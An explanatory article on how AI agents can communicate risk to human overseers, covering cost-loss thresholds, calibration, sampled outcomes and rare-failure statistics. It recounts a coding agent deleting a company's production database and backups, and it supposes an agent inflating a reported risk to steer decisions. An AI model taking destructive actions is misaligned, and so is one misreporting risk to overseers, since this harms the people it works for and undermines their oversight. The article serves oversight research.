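# Showing sampled outcomes or stating probabilities: how AI assistants can report risk to the people who oversee them

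## The overseer's decision and the ways to report a risk

An AI assistant that makes predictions or carries out tasks often has to tell its overseer how likely things are to go wrong. The overseer is whoever judges the AI's prediction or decides whether its action may go ahead. The assistant can state a probability, give a count such as "2 in 100", or show possible outcomes drawn from its own estimate. These forms can carry the same information, but people choose differently when told a risk than when shown it, especially when the bad outcome is rare. Few researchers have studied overseers of AI directly. Most of the evidence comes from people choosing between gambles, reading charts or taking advice, and the theory of when to act on a forecast comes from meteorology.

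Many people already do this job, usually without being given a number for the risk. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 production systems built on AI agents, programs that run commands and change files on a user's behalf. In 15 of them, a person approves or rejects individual operations while the agent works. By default, the coding agent Claude Code needs the user's approval before it runs a command or modifies a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that on some of these approval prompts, the user can bring up an explanation of the command and its risk with a keystroke before anything runs.

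Sometimes an AI agent acts before anyone can decide whether it should. In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent had hit a credential problem in a test environment and guessed at a fix, and the cloud provider's system deleted the data without asking for confirmation. The provider said it had restored the data.

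### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an agent does ask before running a clean-up script on a company database. The script should remove only stale records, but there is a 2% chance that it also deletes records the company needs. This means that among a very large number of requests like this one, the script would delete needed records in 2% of them. The loss would be 1,000 units, which could be money or hours of work. An engineer can prevent the loss by checking the script first, which would take 10 units.

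Checking costs 10 units whatever happens. Running the script unchecked costs nothing 98 times in 100 and 1,000 units the other two times, which averages 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units. So the overseer should order the check. For the general rule, write *p* for the probability of the deletion, *L* for the loss and *C* for the cost of the check. Going ahead unchecked costs *pL* on average, and checking is cheaper whenever *pL* > *C*, or

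*p* > *C*/*L*.

The ratio *C*/*L* is the approval threshold. Here it is 10/1,000, or 1%, and the script's risk is 2%. Over a thousand such requests, an overseer would spend 10,000 units checking every script, or lose about 20,000 by checking none. Most people would call both 0.5% and 2% "very unlikely", but under this threshold the overseer should approve a script at 0.5% without checking it and check one at 2%.

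Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model, which dates back to the early twentieth century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, derives it the same way for someone deciding whether to protect against bad weather. In the studies Richardson cites, the ratio is 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A threshold of 1% is therefore at the low end of what people face in practice. The rule applies to agents with little change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the cost of reviewing an action with the expected harm from leaving it unreviewed. In the simplest case, the overseer should review everything if the harm is larger and nothing if it is smaller.

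That all-or-nothing answer depends on errors not affecting later actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* shows that if one unreviewed mistake makes later ones worse, some review can be worthwhile even when the harm from a single action is less than the cost of reviewing it. In its example of a low-stakes agent, the expected harm is a third of the review cost, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions.

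The example also assumes a perfect check. At a 2% risk, a check that catches only half of the dangerous scripts would save 10 units on average, the same amount it costs, so the threshold would rise to 2%. Richardson flags two more limitations. The model assumes that someone can put a number on the loss, and that the overseer cares only about average expense over the long run. A company that could not survive a single 1,000-unit loss has good reason to check scripts even when the risk is well below 1%.

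Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, calculates how far these two goals can diverge. In the paper's example, a hazard strikes once in 30 days on average, and protecting against it costs a tenth of the loss. Average loss is lowest when the warning system raises a false alarm on 8% of the harmless days. Keeping losses in the worst months as low as possible requires false alarms on 23% of those days. The gap widens as the event becomes rarer. For an overseer, *C*/*L* is the right threshold for keeping average costs down, but it is probably too high for avoiding disasters.

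### Why the overseer needs a probability, and a calibrated one

If an agent leaves out the probability and reports only "safe" or "unsafe", whoever set its cut-off has made the overseer's decision without knowing the overseer's costs. Suppose the same script is to run on a test database that an engineer can rebuild for 100 units. The threshold is now 10%, so a 2% risk should go through unchecked, and a single verdict can't suit both databases. Richardson shows the same problem with yes-or-no rain forecasts from the winter of 2001–02. Users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit that perfect forecasts would have brought them, while users below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users when each user acted at their own threshold.

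The overseer can take the agent's stated probabilities at face value only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the actions given a 2% chance of failure do fail, and likewise for other probabilities. If 4% of those actions fail, the overseer can correct for this by reading that agent's "2%" as 4%. Even a perfectly calibrated agent may not help the overseer tell dangerous scripts from the rest. If 2% of all scripts fail, for example, an agent can be perfectly calibrated by giving every script a 2% chance of failure.

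Calibration is also a property only of many reports taken together. The 2% figure for this script is a single-event probability, the chance that one particular event will happen. Whether or not the script deletes needed records, the result can't show that 2% was wrong.

### The same risk in six forms

Here is how the agent could put its estimate to the overseer.

- A stated probability: "There is a 2% chance that this script deletes records the company needs."
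- A normalized frequency, which is a probability rewritten as a count out of a round number: "In 2 out of 100 runs like this one, the script deletes records the company needs."
- Twenty outcomes listed together. The overseer sees one screen with twenty lines, each a possible result: "4,212 expired sessions removed, nothing else changed", then another much like it, and perhaps, somewhere down the page, "expired sessions removed, March invoices deleted".
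- Outcomes shown one at a time. The lines are the same, but each has the screen to itself and then gives way to the next, so that the overseer has to keep the tally in memory.
- A grid of 100 icons, ten rows of ten, with 98 squares in grey and 2 in red.
- A number joined to samples: "There is a 2% chance that this script deletes records the company needs. Twenty possible results are below", followed by the list.

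The percentage, the frequency and the grid all show exactly 2%, but a list of twenty outcomes cannot, because the share of deletions among twenty lines moves in steps of 5%. Each line is a sampled outcome, one possible result drawn from the AI's estimate. A list with no deletion looks like no risk, and a list with one looks like 5%. The difference between the share in a sample and the true probability is called sampling error. Forecasters face it whenever they estimate a probability from samples. For instance, the rainfall system in *MW-Nowcast* (2026) produces a set of possible forecasts, takes the share in which rain reaches a given rate as the probability of that much rain, and compares this share with the user's threshold. An overseer who did the same with twenty outcomes and a 1% threshold would order a check if any line showed a deletion and let the script run otherwise.

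Samples describe the possible loss in more detail than a probability does. The threshold depends on the loss as well as the probability, and an overseer who sees only "2%" has to imagine the loss. A sample such as "March invoices deleted" gives a fair idea of what would be gone and how hard it would be to rebuild. A report can include both a probability and samples, but it will be longer and may confuse the overseer, because a list with one deletion in twenty suggests a risk of 5% rather than the 2% printed above it.

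Psychologists distinguish learning by description, in which a person gets a summary of the outcomes and their chances, from learning by experience, in which a person sees outcomes one after another. The percentage and the frequency are forms of description, and showing outcomes one at a time is a form of experience. Twenty lines on a single screen fall somewhere between the two, because the overseer sees individual results but sees them all at once and doesn't have to remember them.

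An outcome can also come from a trial run instead of the AI's estimate. In the system of *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a coding agent's command runs first, and an approver then reads a report of its effects and decides whether to keep the result. The approver is another AI model, but a human overseer could read the same kind of report. The approver's instructions include a warning, which would suit a human equally well, that the absence of an observed network or credential effect does not prove that the command is safe. For the database script, the overseer should expect a single trial run to be clean 98% of the time.

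### Relying on the report

Researchers sort the mistakes people make when using AI advice into two kinds. Drawing on the literature, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Both terms describe what people do rather than how much they trust the system. A person can distrust an AI and still follow its advice because they have no better option.

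Reliance can be seen only where the person and the AI would have chosen differently. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines the level of reliance as the probability that the decision-maker follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from the choice they would have made alone. Suppose an overseer would have let 50 scripts through, but the AI recommended checking them. If the overseer follows the AI on 40 of them, the level of reliance is 0.8. Whether that is too much depends on how good the AI's recommendations were.

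It is harder to judge whether someone relied correctly on advice when the advice is "2%" than when it is a plain answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) separates two ways of grading reliance that researchers often conflate. Outcome-graded reliance counts accepting the AI's recommendation as appropriate if the recommendation turns out to be correct. Strategy-graded reliance counts it as appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person. The same distinction applies to the overseer's own choice. Someone who approves the clean-up script without checking it will see nothing go wrong 98 times in 100, so a grader who looked only at outcomes would score nearly all of those approvals as successes. But every approval was a mistake, because it risked an average loss of 20 units to save 10. In what follows, a right decision means one that was right given the true probability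 and the losses from each option.

### Three aims that can conflict

A good report could be one that matches the AI's own estimate, one that leaves the overseer with a belief that matches the true risk, or one that leads to the right decision. These aims are distinct, though a well-calibrated AI with an attentive overseer may achieve all three at once. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, made a similar distinction for weather forecasts between consistency (the forecast matches the forecaster's judgement), quality (it matches the weather that followed) and value (it benefits the people who make decisions with it). Consistency and value correspond closely to the first and third aims. Quality differs from the second because it measures the accuracy of the forecast itself rather than of the belief the reader forms from it.

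That belief can be wrong even when the agent reports its estimate faithfully. The agent may underestimate the risk at 0.5% and report 0.5%, so the overseer skips a check that was worth making. Or the agent may correctly report 2%, and the overseer may take that to mean "practically never".

A right decision is weak evidence of a right belief. An overseer who thinks the script has a 10% chance of deleting needed records is wrong by a factor of five but still makes the right decision, which is to order the check. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) makes the same point about formulas for combining two probability estimates. Formulas that give substantially different probabilities can all lead to the same decision when the threshold is one half, so counting right decisions at one threshold would miss the difference.

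The most awkward conflict is between reporting honestly and getting the overseer to make the right decision. Suppose the agent's developers find that overseers ignore "2%" but act on "10%". If the agent estimated 2% but reported 10%, the overseer would have the database script checked, which is the right decision, but would hold a false belief about the risk. That belief would do harm if the costs changed. If the check cost 50 units, the threshold for checking would be 5%, and the overseer, believing the risk was 10%, would spend 50 units to avoid an average loss of 20.

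Samples allow the same distortion, though less obviously. An agent could always include one deletion among its twenty outcomes to show the overseer what a failure would look like. The overseer would then rightly check the script, but could conclude that the risk was 5% unless the agent said it had included the deletion on purpose.

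## Where an AI's probabilities and samples come from

The "2%" in the agent's report on the clean-up script can come from several different calculations, and so can the twenty outcomes. AI assistants of this kind run on language models, which write text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, its probability is

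*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. At a low temperature the top-scoring token is almost certain to win, and at a high one the choice spreads over more tokens.

### Three ways to get a number

Suppose the developers ask the model whether the script will delete needed records, and tell it to answer "yes" or "no". They can read the probability of "yes" before the software picks a token. This token probability measures how likely the model is to write "yes" in reply to that exact question. The developers may need to adjust it, using questions with known answers, before it matches the risk. It works best for one-word replies, because the probability of a longer answer is divided among its possible wordings.

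The developers can also ask the model to state a percentage. It generates the digits in "2%" as tokens, like the rest of its text, and they need not match the probability it assigns to "yes".

A slower method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. With *N* answers, the estimated probability of an answer *v* is the number of times it appears divided by *N*. The entropy, −Σ *P*(*v*) log₂ *P*(*v*), measures the overall disagreement. With ten answers, it is 0 when all of them agree and 1 when they split five to five. For one-word replies at a temperature of 1, the estimated probability approaches the token probability as *N* grows. The two can differ widely when the model reasons in writing first, because the reasoning has often determined the answer before the final token. The model could then give "no" a token probability of 99.9% in a single run even though one run in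 ten ends in "yes".

*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) compared how well the three methods separate right answers from wrong ones. It measured this by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On school mathematics problems, the small model Llama 3 8B scored 0.64 with stated confidence, 0.69 with token probabilities and 0.89 with agreement among repeated answers. On general-knowledge questions, the scores were 0.61, 0.52 and 0.75. Agreement also beat stated confidence for the larger GPT-4o, though only by 0.69 to 0.64 on the knowledge questions.

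Repeated answers can also show why a model is unsure. Asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model sometimes named Robert Borden and sometimes Arthur Meighen, and noted that the office changed hands in July. The model had the facts, but the question was unclear. Nan and colleagues found that clarifying such questions brought the answers much closer together, but did little when the model lacked a fact. If an agent's answers about the script differ on what counts as a stale record, the overseer should probably clarify the instruction first.

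### What stated confidence follows

Confidence in an answer is supposed to mean the probability that the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether this holds for the confidence that models state in writing. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence without being told what would come next. Later it saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, which would send it to a fictitious user, or to abstain. Kumaran then compared how well the earlier rating predicted this decision with how well it predicted correctness.

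Ratings on a worded scale predicted the decision better in all eight combinations of four models and two question sets. The median gap in AUROC was 0.13, compared with about 0.02 for token probabilities. Token probabilities were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the ratings.

Even if the ratings were only noisy estimates of correctness, a model that abstained whenever its rating fell below some cut-off would produce a gap like this. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would commit to an answer, but its predictions of whether the answer was right were close to chance. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern. The tests used exam-style questions, not actions. If the result carries over to actions, an agent's "98% sure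 this is safe" partly measures how ready the agent is to run the script, so an overseer needs evidence that doesn't depend on that readiness.

Agents also report confidence in words, such as "I think" or "it is likely". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, asked whether each model uses such phrases consistently by its own standard. They measured the model's confidence in a sentence as the share of fresh answers to the same question that did not contradict it, and averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing a given phrase.

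Across 13 models and 11 sets of questions, the average confidence behind a phrase predicted the confidence behind new sentences containing it with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16 within the same set. The error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29 in a different set. The averages for different phrases were close together. Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across sets, but sentences with no hedge accounted for much of that similarity. Without them, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. An overseer can therefore learn something from whether an agent hedges, but much less from whether it chooses "probably" or "perhaps".

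### Agents that predict their own success

The chance of success is harder to estimate for a whole task than for a single answer, because many steps have to go right. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents built on three leading models attempted 100 software tasks, and tests decided whether each patch worked. A second agent, running on the same model, estimated the chance of success without being able to run the tests. Before the attempt it could read the task and the code, during the attempt it saw the work so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch.

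| Average over 100 tasks | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Predicted halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Predicted three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Predicted after seeing the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
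| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Gemini's agents succeeded on 22% of the tasks, but after seeing the patches they predicted a 77% success rate. Correcting for this bias would fix the average but would not help tell good patches from bad ones. The AUROC of the predictions made after seeing the patch was 0.51 for Gemini, 0.55 for Claude and 0.58 for GPT.

All three models' predictions separated successes from failures slightly better before they saw the patch than after, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. In one task on the web browser qutebrowser, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success, noting that it might not know the exact name of a setting. After seeing a plausible patch, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

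The predictions fell in the middle of the task, and Claude's ended below its actual success rate. The drop was a poor warning of failure, because confidence fell about as much on attempts that later succeeded as on those that failed. An overseer who stopped an agent when its confidence dropped would stop attempts that were going to succeed nearly as often as those that were going to fail.

Asking the second agent to hunt for bugs brought the predictions closer to reality. In a task on the book catalogue Open Library, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, because it noticed that another part of the program would still leave the new field out of its output, and the fix did fail. For GPT, though, the bug hunt lowered predictions by 11 percentage points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so an overseer could get the same benefit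 by rescaling the original predictions. A useful check should lower predictions more on bad patches than on good ones. The bug hunt did this for Gemini (18 points on bad patches and 5 on good ones) and Claude (16 and 8), but neither result was statistically significant. The bug hunt also cost $0.52 a patch, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

Failure in this study meant failing the tests, and it happened most of the time. Kaddour and colleagues did not test how well agents judge a 2% chance of destroying data.

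### Three ways to get samples

Developers collect repeated answers by asking the model the same question in a new conversation each time, so that no reply can affect the next. If the question is "What will happen when this script runs?", the share of replies that describe a deletion estimates how often the model predicts one.

In a trial run, the agent runs the script in a test environment, such as a copy of the database. The share of runs that fail estimates the failure rate in that environment, which is useful to the extent that the copy resembles the real database. If the script always does the same thing and the copy never changes, twenty runs will all have the same outcome. To reveal a 2% risk, the runs have to vary in whatever makes the script fail, such as the contents of the database.

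The option that takes the least compute is to have the model imagine twenty outcomes and write them in one reply, where each line can depend on the lines above it. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce random digits one at a time with all its earlier digits in view. The digits came out roughly even overall, but the model tended to avoid repeating the digit it had just written. This bias was much stronger when only the last digit was in view. Avoiding repeats helps when the aim is an even spread. But a list of script outcomes should be almost all harmless, so a model that avoids repeats may include too many deletions, while one that writes down only typical results will include too few.

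### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

If a model states a 2% risk of a deletion, about one in fifty of its sampled outcomes should include one. Tests on much simpler cases suggest that many models would not meet this standard. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to pick A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, one pick per call. It picked A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the two probabilities, it picked B instead. When they asked it for the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%.

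Jang and colleagues measured the mismatch by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The distance between a 70/30 split and a 100/0 split, for example, is 0.3. They tried eight prompts that asked for one draw at a time, including some with step-by-step reasoning, and the average distance never fell below 0.43. Asking for a list of examples or for the probabilities reduced it to 0.03, partly because the prompt already contained the probabilities and the model only had to repeat them. Survey questions were a harder test because the model had to supply the public's answers from its own knowledge. Its descriptions were 0.22 away from the real results, and its pooled answers in the role of 100 different respondents were 0.46 away.

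Newer models have the same problem. Gu and colleagues told three Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, each with equal probability. If the models had followed the instruction, an attacker who watched and then struck the least-inspected server would have succeeded 75% of the time. Against the models' actual choices, the attacker would have succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time, so in the worst cases one server received about 0.1% of inspections instead of 25%. If a model can almost never pick an outcome that should have a 25% chance, it can certainly do the same with a deletion that should have a 2% chance.

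A model can also give a rare outcome far too much probability. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small model that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the model assigned heads a probability of 68%. In their tests, larger untrained models did no better overall.

Much of the problem seems to come from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Jang and colleagues tracked OLMo-2, whose training process is fully public, and found that the average distance rose at each of three stages of this training, from 0.24 to 0.44. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss of variety to human raters, who compare replies for this training and tend to favour familiar text. Raising the temperature does not undo this loss. In Jang and colleagues' tests, the gap between the top two scores was sometimes over 14. Restoring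 a 70/30 split from a gap of 14 would take a temperature near 17, but the maximum available was 2.

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no training. The model writes out possible responses with a probability for each. On the survey questions, Jang and colleagues found this about as accurate as asking for the distribution directly. When Arabi and colleagues tried it on their small model with unfamiliar distributions, the error fell only from 0.59 to 0.52, because the model's written probabilities were about as wrong as its draws. Verbalized sampling therefore depends on the model's ability to write good probabilities.

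Training can narrow the gap. Arabi and colleagues had the model make 64 draws at a time and rewarded each draw by

2 × (target probability of its outcome − share of the other draws with that outcome).

If the target for heads is 0.5% and 40 of the other 63 draws are heads, another head earns a reward of 2 × (0.005 − 0.635) = −1.26, so heads become less likely. The size of the reward matters for rare outcomes. If the model learns only whether an outcome is too common or too rare, training pushes an outcome with a target of 0.1% up to about 1.1%. With the full reward, the coin's chance of heads fell from 68% to 4%, which is still eight times the target. On kinds of distribution the model had never seen in training, the error fell from 0.59 to 0.38.

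Developers can avoid the problem by taking the random choice away from the model. Gu and colleagues found that strong models could turn a random number supplied from outside into a draw from a simple distribution. Ordinary code can also make the draw. If the model states a 2% chance of a deletion, a program can include a deletion in each sample with that probability. The samples then match the stated probability apart from sampling error, including any mistake in it.

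### Whether a model can describe its own spread of answers

An agent could give the overseer a short summary of everything it considers possible, instead of one number or a long list. For the script, the summary might be "It will almost certainly remove only expired sessions, but there is a small chance that it also deletes the March invoices." *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score called SelfReflect, which measures how well such a summary matches the answers the model would actually give.

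Their definition of an ideal summary starts from a set of sampled answers *A*, a summary *S* and one further answer *B* from the same model. The summary is ideal if

*I*(*A*; *B*) = *I*(*S*; *B*),

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In other words, someone who reads only the summary can predict the model's next answer as well as someone who reads all the samples. A summary that leaves out the invoices fails, and so does one that presents their deletion as an even chance.

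The score comes from a masked-word test. The model produces a new answer, and the test hides one word of it, say "invoices" in "March invoices deleted". A second language model predicts the hidden word twice, once from 50 sampled answers and once from the summary alone. Each prediction is a set of probabilities over words, and SelfReflect measures the distance between the two sets. It repeats this for every word except very common ones in 50 new answers, and averages over 1,000 questions. A low score means that the summary led to nearly the same predictions as the samples. The test scored good summaries better than ones that omitted some possibilities in 94% of cases. It also agreed with the majority choice of human raters nearly as well as the raters agreed with one another (0.69 against 0.72 on a scale where 1 is full agreement).

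Models did badly when they did not see samples of their own answers. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 91 (lower is better) when it gave only its most likely answer, 94 when it tried to summarize all the possibilities, and 96 when it reasoned about them first. It scored 84 when it read 20 of its own sampled answers and summarized them. Models trained to reason showed the same pattern. Reasoning often produced answers that the model was unlikely to give. On 36% of questions, Qwen's summary offered several answers although its samples all gave the same one. Sampling first took about three times as long as giving a single answer.

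This need not conflict with the accurate descriptions that Jang and colleagues got from a single call. They asked about a distribution in the prompt or in the world, whereas Kirchhof and colleagues asked how the model's own answers would vary. A model may be able to estimate how often clean-up scripts go wrong but not how often its own answers would predict a deletion. To find the second rate, the developers should draw the samples and have the model summarize them.

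A perfect SelfReflect score means only that the summary is faithful to the model's answers. The answers themselves may all be wrong.

### Twenty successes from one mistake

Suppose the agent misreads the script and estimates a 0.1% chance of a deletion when the real chance is 2%. Twenty samples drawn from its estimate will show no deletion 98% of the time. Ten thousand samples will show about ten deletions, which closely matches the agent's estimate but not the real risk. More sampling reduces sampling error but doesn't correct the misreading, because every sample comes from the same model. If the agent is certain that the script is harmless, all twenty samples will show success, however dangerous the script is.

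Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied mistakes of this kind in quiz questions. They define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives in its single most likely reply and repeats across 15 random samples, even if the wording varies. In nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors held steady or increased. On science questions, a detector that looks for disagreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88 for inconsistent errors but 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones, so at worst it tended to rate wrong answers as more trustworthy than right ones.

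Reasoning appears to make a model's wrong answers more uniform. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models, changing only whether their reasoning mode was on, and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. That chance was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. On a set of competition mathematics problems, for example, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the share of problems they mostly got wrong fell by a factor of about 2.7. An overseer of a reasoning agent should therefore see fewer mistakes, but the agent's samples are more likely to be unanimous when it is wrong.

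A second model can help, because it may not share the first one's mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. The evidence is less encouraging for harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that a frontier model was wrong on 48% of the graduate-level science questions where at least 80% of its answers agreed. Confident errors often recurred under different prompts and, in an exploratory check, in models from different companies. Agreement between models was also unreliable in the agent study by Kaddour and colleagues. In 87% of tasks, all three models agreed before the attempt on whether the patch would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the models looked for bugs in finished patches, they agreed on 44% of tasks,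 and 38% of the shared predictions were right.

Trial runs can expose a mistake that the agent's own samples never will, because they run the script on a database instead of relying on the agent's understanding of it. They help less when the same agent designs the test. If the agent wrongly believes the invoice table is stale, it may leave the table out of the test copy, and then all twenty trial runs will show no problem either.

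## How many samples it takes to reveal a rare failure

Even when the agent has understood the script correctly, a short list of outcomes will usually hide the risk. Suppose the true chance of a deletion is 2%, and the developers draw outcomes from the true distribution, each independent of the others. One outcome is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* outcomes are all harmless is

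(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For the script, the chance of seeing no deletions is 67% with 20 outcomes and 13% with 100. An overseer who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion needs 149 outcomes, the smallest *n* for which 0.98ⁿ is below 5%. For any rare failure with probability *p*, the same 95% chance requires about 3/*p* outcomes.

| Chance of failure | Chance that 20 outcomes are all clean | Chance that 100 outcomes are all clean | Outcomes needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
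|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | under 0.01% | 29 |
| 2% | 67% | 13% | 149 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 90% | 61% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 2,995 |

When the risk of a deletion is 2%, a list of twenty sampled outcomes can't show that rate exactly, because each outcome counts for 5%. About 27% of lists contain one deletion and 6% contain two or more. An overseer who orders the check only when a deletion appears would therefore order it for about a third of the lists, even though it is worth doing every time.

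### What a clean list rules out

Twenty harmless outcomes do put a limit on the risk, but a high one. If the chance of a deletion were 14%, a list of twenty would still come out clean about 5% of the time, and at any higher rate clean lists would be rarer than that. Statisticians call this the 95% upper limit. It comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

*CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula to control software trained by trial and error, where 45 runs without a failure rule out a failure rate above 5% with 90% confidence. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* runs without a failure. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a planned benchmark for AI agents that work on networks, uses this rule to set its sample size at a few hundred runs per condition, to support a claim that the chance of damage is under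 1%.

For a 1% failure rate, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the number of clean trials needed at 299. The database overseer would therefore need 299 sampled outcomes without a deletion to be 95% confident that a script's risk is below the approval threshold. This would be a very strict entry test. A script with a true risk of 0.5% is safe enough to run unchecked, but it would fail the test 78% of the time because at least one of the 299 outcomes would be a deletion.

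The upper limit is not an estimate of the risk, and the cost-loss rule needs an estimate. An overseer can get one by combining the list with what they knew before. Suppose that one in 50 similar scripts has deleted needed records. If the overseer uses this record as a prior (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 49), the estimated risk after *k* deletions in *n* outcomes is

(1 + *k*)/(50 + *n*).

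A clean list of twenty gives 1/70, or 1.4%, and a list with one deletion gives 2/70, or 2.9%. Both are above 1%, so the overseer should order the check in either case. The result depends heavily on the prior. Someone who initially considered every risk from 0 to 100% equally likely would use (1 + *k*)/(2 + *n*) and get 4.5% from the same clean list, so anyone reporting such an estimate should also state the prior. Under the first prior, 51 clean outcomes would bring the estimate below 1%. That is far fewer than the 299 needed for 95% confidence, because keeping average losses low requires only a good estimate.

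These calculations assume that the outcomes are new evidence about the script, as the results of trial runs are. Outcomes that a program draws from a stated 2% chance of failure add no such evidence, so even if the list contains no failures, the overseer has no reason to think the risk is lower than 2%.

Kaur measures the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable a result is under one hypothesis compared with another. Suppose the overseer thinks it equally likely that the script's risk is 2% or 0.5%. Twenty clean trial runs are 0.74 times as probable at 2% as at 0.5%, so they lower the chance of the higher risk only from 50% to 42%. A single deletion in twenty runs would instead raise it to 75%. In a long test, a clean record can be stronger evidence than a single failure. Kaur calculates that this is true when 520 trials are used to distinguish a 1% rate from a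 0.5% rate. One failure in 520 also favors the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five.

All these figures assume independent runs. If a deletion depends entirely on what the database contains, twenty runs on the same copy give no more information than one, and the chance of a list with no deletions is 98% instead of 67%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a single hidden factor determines the outcome of every attempt an agent makes.

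If an agent never succeeds at a dangerous task in testing, that is limited evidence about whether it would succeed over repeated attempts. In one example, the task has four steps, and the agent has failed all ten test attempts at each step. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the start, this record supports a claim that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that claim for only 10 attempts.

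### Why most short lists understate the risk

The number of deletions in a list follows a binomial distribution, whose skewness is

(1 − 2*p*)/√(*np*(1 − *p*)).

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is 0 for a symmetric distribution and positive for one with a long tail of high values. For a 2% risk, the number of failures in a sample has a skewness of 1.53 with 20 outcomes and 0.69 with 100. Skewness is large when the risk *p* and the number of outcomes *n* are both small, and it is 0 when *p* is one half.

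A list of twenty outcomes contains 0.4 deletions on average, but most lists contain none, and the few with two or three raise the average. Over many lists the share of deletions averages 2%, so the sampling is unbiased in the statistical sense. But an overseer deciding about one script sees only one list, and with 34 outcomes or fewer, that list is more likely than not to show no deletions.

Longer lists reduce the imbalance. A list of 50 outcomes can show exactly 2%, and 37% of such lists do, while 36% understate the risk and 26% overstate it. *Decisions from experience* (Hertwig and Pleskac, 2010) gives the example of an event with a 10% chance. In ten draws, a person has a 35% chance of seeing it less often than expected and a 26% chance of seeing it more often. This gap of 9 percentage points shrinks to 5 at forty draws.

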